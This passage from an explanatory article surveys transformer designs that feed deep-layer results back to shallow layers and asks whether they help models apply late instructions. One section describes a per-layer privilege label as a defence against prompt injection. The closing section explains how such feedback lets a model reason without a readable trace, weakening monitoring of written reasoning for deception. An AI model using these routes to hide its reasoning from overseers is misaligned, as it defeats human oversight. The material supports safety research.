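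Looping could make a single late conclusion available in time, even though it can't support an endless chain. If the consequence of the dosing rule forms at layer 24 of the first pass, the question's tokens can read it throughout the second pass, including at layers 12 to 20. This helps only if training has taught the model to use the second pass in this way. *T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that some looped models also let early loops read the cached results of later ones. This does carry deep results back to an earlier stage of computation.

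Models normally have to learn to loop during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, instead looped the middle layers of finished models. Simply running a block of layers again tends to damage the output, because it pushes the state beyond what the later layers have learned to handle. They therefore take $K$ smaller steps, each of which makes only a fraction $1/K$ of the change that the block proposes. If $g$ stands for the block and $x$ for the state before a step, the state after it is

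$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \frac{g(x) - x}{K}$$

Suppose the block would normally move one number in the state from 2 to 6. With $K = 2$, the first step goes halfway, to 4. The block then runs again from 4, and if its output is now 7, the second step goes halfway from 4 to 7, to 5.5. The state stays close to the range that the later layers normally receive, but the block computes the second step from the result of the first. The standard recipe also blends this result with the block's ordinary output.

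With four layers and $K = 3$, the method adds eight layer passes, or 20% more in a 40-layer model. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 57.1% to 59.8%. Across 45 combinations of model and test, 27 scores rose by more than 0.3 percentage points, 12 barely changed and 6 fell. Some of the headline results come from the best configuration for each family of models. A trial on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model is more informative because Chen and colleagues fixed its settings in advance. In that trial, accuracy rose on all eight tests, by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

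The effect of looping depends heavily on which layers are looped. Looping four of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base raised its average score by 0.55 points, whereas looping all of them lowered it by 27.7. A short loop also does little to help when a rule takes effect only in late layers. If the loop covers layers 18 to 21, a conclusion that forms at layer 24 never passes through it.

### Passing deep results to later tokens

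The feedback transformer, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives every layer access to results from the whole stack. It stores one memory vector for each token, a weighted mixture of that token's states at all layers:

$$m_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell\, h_t^{\ell}$$

The weights $w_\ell$ are learned and add up to 1. Every layer of a later token attends to these mixtures, so even the first layer can read one that includes a conclusion from layer 24. But training then has to process the tokens one after another.

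Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026), in *The Recurrent Transformer*, make a smaller change and keep a separate memory for each layer. Ordinarily, the key and value that a layer stores for a token come from the layer's input. In their design, they come from its output:

$$k_j^{\ell} = K h_j^{\ell}, \qquad v_j^{\ell} = V h_j^{\ell}$$

(The formula leaves out some rescaling, and a token still uses an ordinary key and value when it attends to itself.) The result of one badge swap can now pass to the next token within the same layer, so the state no longer has to move up through the layers.

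The benefit for a late rule is much smaller. If a conclusion forms at the rule's tokens in layer 24, it becomes readable at layer 24 instead of layer 25, which is still too late to shape the answer. The design would help more if the rule's tokens built on one another within a layer, because the conclusion could then form in a shallower layer.

Oncescu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on web text and measured their prediction loss, where lower is better. The best ordinary transformer had 24 layers and reached 2.892. A recurrent model with six wider layers reached 2.86. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, was about 3% lower.

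### Sending deep states further down

*T²MLR*, short for Transformer with Temporal Middle-Layer Recurrence, sends results down by many layers at once. It takes a token's state after a deep layer and adds it to the next token's state before a shallower one. In slightly simplified form:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + a_t \odot h_t + b_t \odot W R_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = \text{Norm}\left(h_t^{\text{end}} + R_{t-1}\right)$$

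Here $h_t$ is the current token's state before the shallower layer, $h_t^{\text{end}}$ is its state after the deeper one, and $R$ is the vector that passes from token to token. The model learns the matrix $W$ and the gates $a_t$ and $b_t$, which control how much of each signal gets through. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. If the gates start at zero, the model begins as an ordinary transformer.

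If the pharmacy's model had such a connection from layer 28 to layer 5, the conclusion would still form at the rule's last token in layer 24. The connection would carry it to the next token at layer 5, and the question's tokens could access it there through ordinary attention, well before their window opened at layer 12.

Cai and colleagues trained small models with 30 layers and about 136 million parameters. An ordinary transformer averaged 42.8% on seven tests, and running all its layers twice gave 43.0%. A connection from the last layer to the first gave 43.4%, while one that spanned only layers 13 to 18 gave 44.1%. They also added the connection to an already trained model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. Its score on GSM8K rose to 39.9%, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained the same way without the connection. These differences are modest,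 and there are no repeated runs to show how much they vary by chance. In *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) study a similar connection from one token's deep layer to the next token.

Recirculation, a 2026 method from a group that includes Mozer, is close to a gentler, built-in form of back-patching. As *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes it, the method works on a finished model and blends a token's state at a deep layer $s$ into its state at a shallower layer $d$:

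$$\tilde{z}_d = \beta z_d + \alpha\, \frac{\lVert z_d \rVert}{\lVert z_s \rVert}\, z_s$$

The fraction rescales the deep state to the length of the shallow one. This corrects for differences in size between layers, but not for differences in format, which can also make back-patching fail. Unlike looping, Recirculation can carry a state forward indefinitely, because it sends earlier tokens' results down again each time a new token arrives.

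The full-bandwidth transformer goes furthest. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, return the state from the top layer all the way to the bottom. Normally, only the word that the model has just generated re-enters at the first layer, as the vector $e_t$. In their design, the first layer receives

$$u_t = W_H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W_G e_t)$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the top-layer state that produced the word and $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The word alone carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the state in their main model consists of 1,536 numbers.

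The same trained model can run with this feedback switched off, with feedback while it writes, or with an extra feedback pass over the prompt as well. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by models with one billion parameters, after training on 400 billion tokens and instruction tuning:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Feedback off | Feedback while writing | Feedback while reading and writing |
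|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 |

Since the last three columns use the same weights, the differences between them come from the feedback and not from the extra computation in training. But the extra pass over the prompt adds computation when the model runs, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of carrying deep results back to shallow layers.

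For instructions, it matters whether feedback runs while the model reads the prompt or only while it writes the reply. If feedback runs only during writing, the model reads the system prompt and the question as usual, and nothing from the deep layers returns to the question's tokens. The first word of the reply depends only on that reading, so a one-word answer can't benefit. With the extra pass, each prompt token receives the previous token's top-layer state at its bottom layer, so the question's tokens can attend to the rule's consequence from their early layers.

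Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial sequences to read, from the last token, a state that depended on the start of the sequence. The classifiers were much more accurate in the shallow layers when the last few tokens had received feedback. This shows that the information can be decoded there, but not that the model uses it.

### A privilege label at every layer

Before the model runs, a program can identify whether a passage comes from the operator, the user or a retrieved document, so no deep computation is needed to determine how much authority the passage should have. Models usually receive this information only at the input, through special marker tokens or an added vector, and it may fade as later layers transform the state.

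In 2025, Kariyappa and Suh proposed adding the label again inside the model, in a method they call augmented intermediate representations. If $p(j)$ is the privilege level of token $j$, each layer's state becomes

$$\tilde{h}_j^{\ell} = h_j^{\ell} + e^{\ell}_{p(j)}$$

where $e^{\ell}_{p}$ is a vector that the model learns for each layer and each privilege level. They tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes, such as a web page. Against attacks that used the model's own gradients to find effective wording, the method lowered the success rate by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2 compared with earlier defences that add the label only at the input.

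The label can't arrive late, because it is present wherever a token reads the passage. Adding it also leaves training fully parallel. But the label identifies only who wrote the text. The dosing rule may be labeled as the operator's at every layer, and the model may still compute too late that the rule covers tablets. The method is therefore better suited to cases where a model follows a less authoritative source instead of the instruction. Its success is some evidence that the outcome of such conflicts depends on how strongly the model represents authority.

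### Few of these designs face tests on instructions

The main experiments on the Recurrent Transformer, *T²MLR* and training-free looping measure prediction loss, knowledge or reasoning, which don't show whether a model obeys a system prompt. Wang and colleagues did run instruction-following benchmarks, but the scores barely differed between the three ways of running the model.

That result counts against any large general benefit, but it is weak evidence about late instructions in particular. If most failures on a benchmark happen because an instruction is missing or outweighed, a route from deep layers to shallow ones can fix few of them. A one-billion-parameter model may also fail often for reasons unrelated to timing.

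The full-bandwidth transformer would suit a direct test because researchers can switch its feedback on and off without changing its weights. They could ask yes-or-no questions about the pharmacy's returns policy that require the model to work out that "the above does not apply to medicines". If the model works out this caveat too late, feedback while writing should leave the first word of the answer unchanged, but an extra pass over the prompt should correct it. As a control, they could run the same extra pass with top-layer states from a copy of the policy without the caveat. This would keep the amount of computation the same and remove only the conclusion that is supposed to arrive sooner.

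### What recurrence costs in training

In training, an ordinary 24-layer transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, so even a text of 8,192 tokens takes only 24 sequential layer computations. If each token's computation depends on the previous token's top-layer output, the same text takes 24 × 8,192, or 196,608.

Wang and colleagues avoid most of this by approximating the feedback. They first run the whole text in the ordinary way, then shift the top-layer states one token to the right and run the whole text again with those states as input. Three such passes take 72 layers in sequence. They used one pass for 75% of training, two for 22% and three for 3%, which multiplies the computation by

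$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.22 \times 2 + 0.03 \times 3 = 1.28$$

Three passes train only two steps of feedback, although a reply may involve hundreds. Using three passes for a small share of training still kept the model stable far beyond two steps. Without three-pass training, the prediction loss became unstable after a few steps.

Cai and colleagues use a similar approximation with 16 refinement passes through the connected layers, which makes training take two to four times as long. Text generation has at most about 8% more overhead per token. They acknowledge that an ordinary transformer can overtake their smallest model given the same training time. Whether such a design beats an ordinary transformer therefore depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, examines this issue for looped models.

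Oncescu and colleagues keep the exact calculation but reorganise how the chip fetches data, so memory traffic for $N$ tokens grows in proportion to $N \log N$ instead of $N^2$. The tokens still have to go through each layer in order.

Recurrence may partly make up for its sequential training by reducing the need for many layers. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared recurrent and ordinary models with about the same computation per step, on language and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The recurrent models did best with two to four layers, while the ordinary models kept benefiting from more. In Sokoban, a two-layer recurrent model at first had less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves, which suggests that it continued its planning from one step to the next. Fewer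 layers per token would shorten the sequential part of training, though they wouldn't make the tokens independent.

Approximate training may also limit what a model learns to track. Mozer and colleagues argue that any model trained entirely in parallel across the text is limited in how it can update a state. Cai and colleagues tested a four-layer *T²MLR* model on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. The model also had to look up each result in a list in the prompt. It was nearly perfect on sequences of up to 32 rearrangements, the longest in its training data. A four-layer transformer that combines rearrangements in pairs can track only $2^4 = 16$, and the ordinary transformer in the experiment failed to learn the task. But the *T²MLR* model became less accurate on longer sequences, so it had not learned to follow changes indefinitely.

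### Reasoning that leaves no readable text

The same connections that could deliver a rule in time also let a model reason at greater length without writing anything down. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah (2026) proposed a measure of this, opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out without passing through a readable step, such as written reasoning. Counting each layer as one step, a 40-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer has roughly these depths:

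| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40 |
| One extra feedback pass over the prompt | 80 |
| All layers looped three times | 120 |
| Top-to-bottom feedback at every written token | 4,040 |

An ordinary transformer's longest chain of computation is also 4,040 steps, but it has to pass through the words the model writes. Feedback at every token lets the model complete the chain without writing any of it down.

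Companies and researchers read models' written reasoning for signs of deception or plans to break a rule. This method is already imperfect, but when a plan takes an ordinary model more than 40 steps, the model has to leave some trace of it in words, even if those words are misleading. A model that feeds deep results back to its shallow layers at every token does not have to leave that trace.

Early signs suggest that models would use the extra room. Wang and colleagues trained a base model on 200 billion tokens, and it often wrote shorter reasoning with feedback on. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, possibly because the training examples spelled out every step and the model learned to imitate them. Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and they suggest tools that read the hidden states directly. Researchers already struggle to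 tell which information in a hidden state a model uses, and these tools would face the same problem.

If the model reaches the right conclusion only at layer 24, one extra pass over the prompt would bring that conclusion to the question's tokens in time, so a late instruction doesn't require feedback at every token. The extra pass would only double the opaque serial depth, though it would also double the compute needed to read the prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried one or more extra passes on multiple-choice tests, most of the improvement came from the first.
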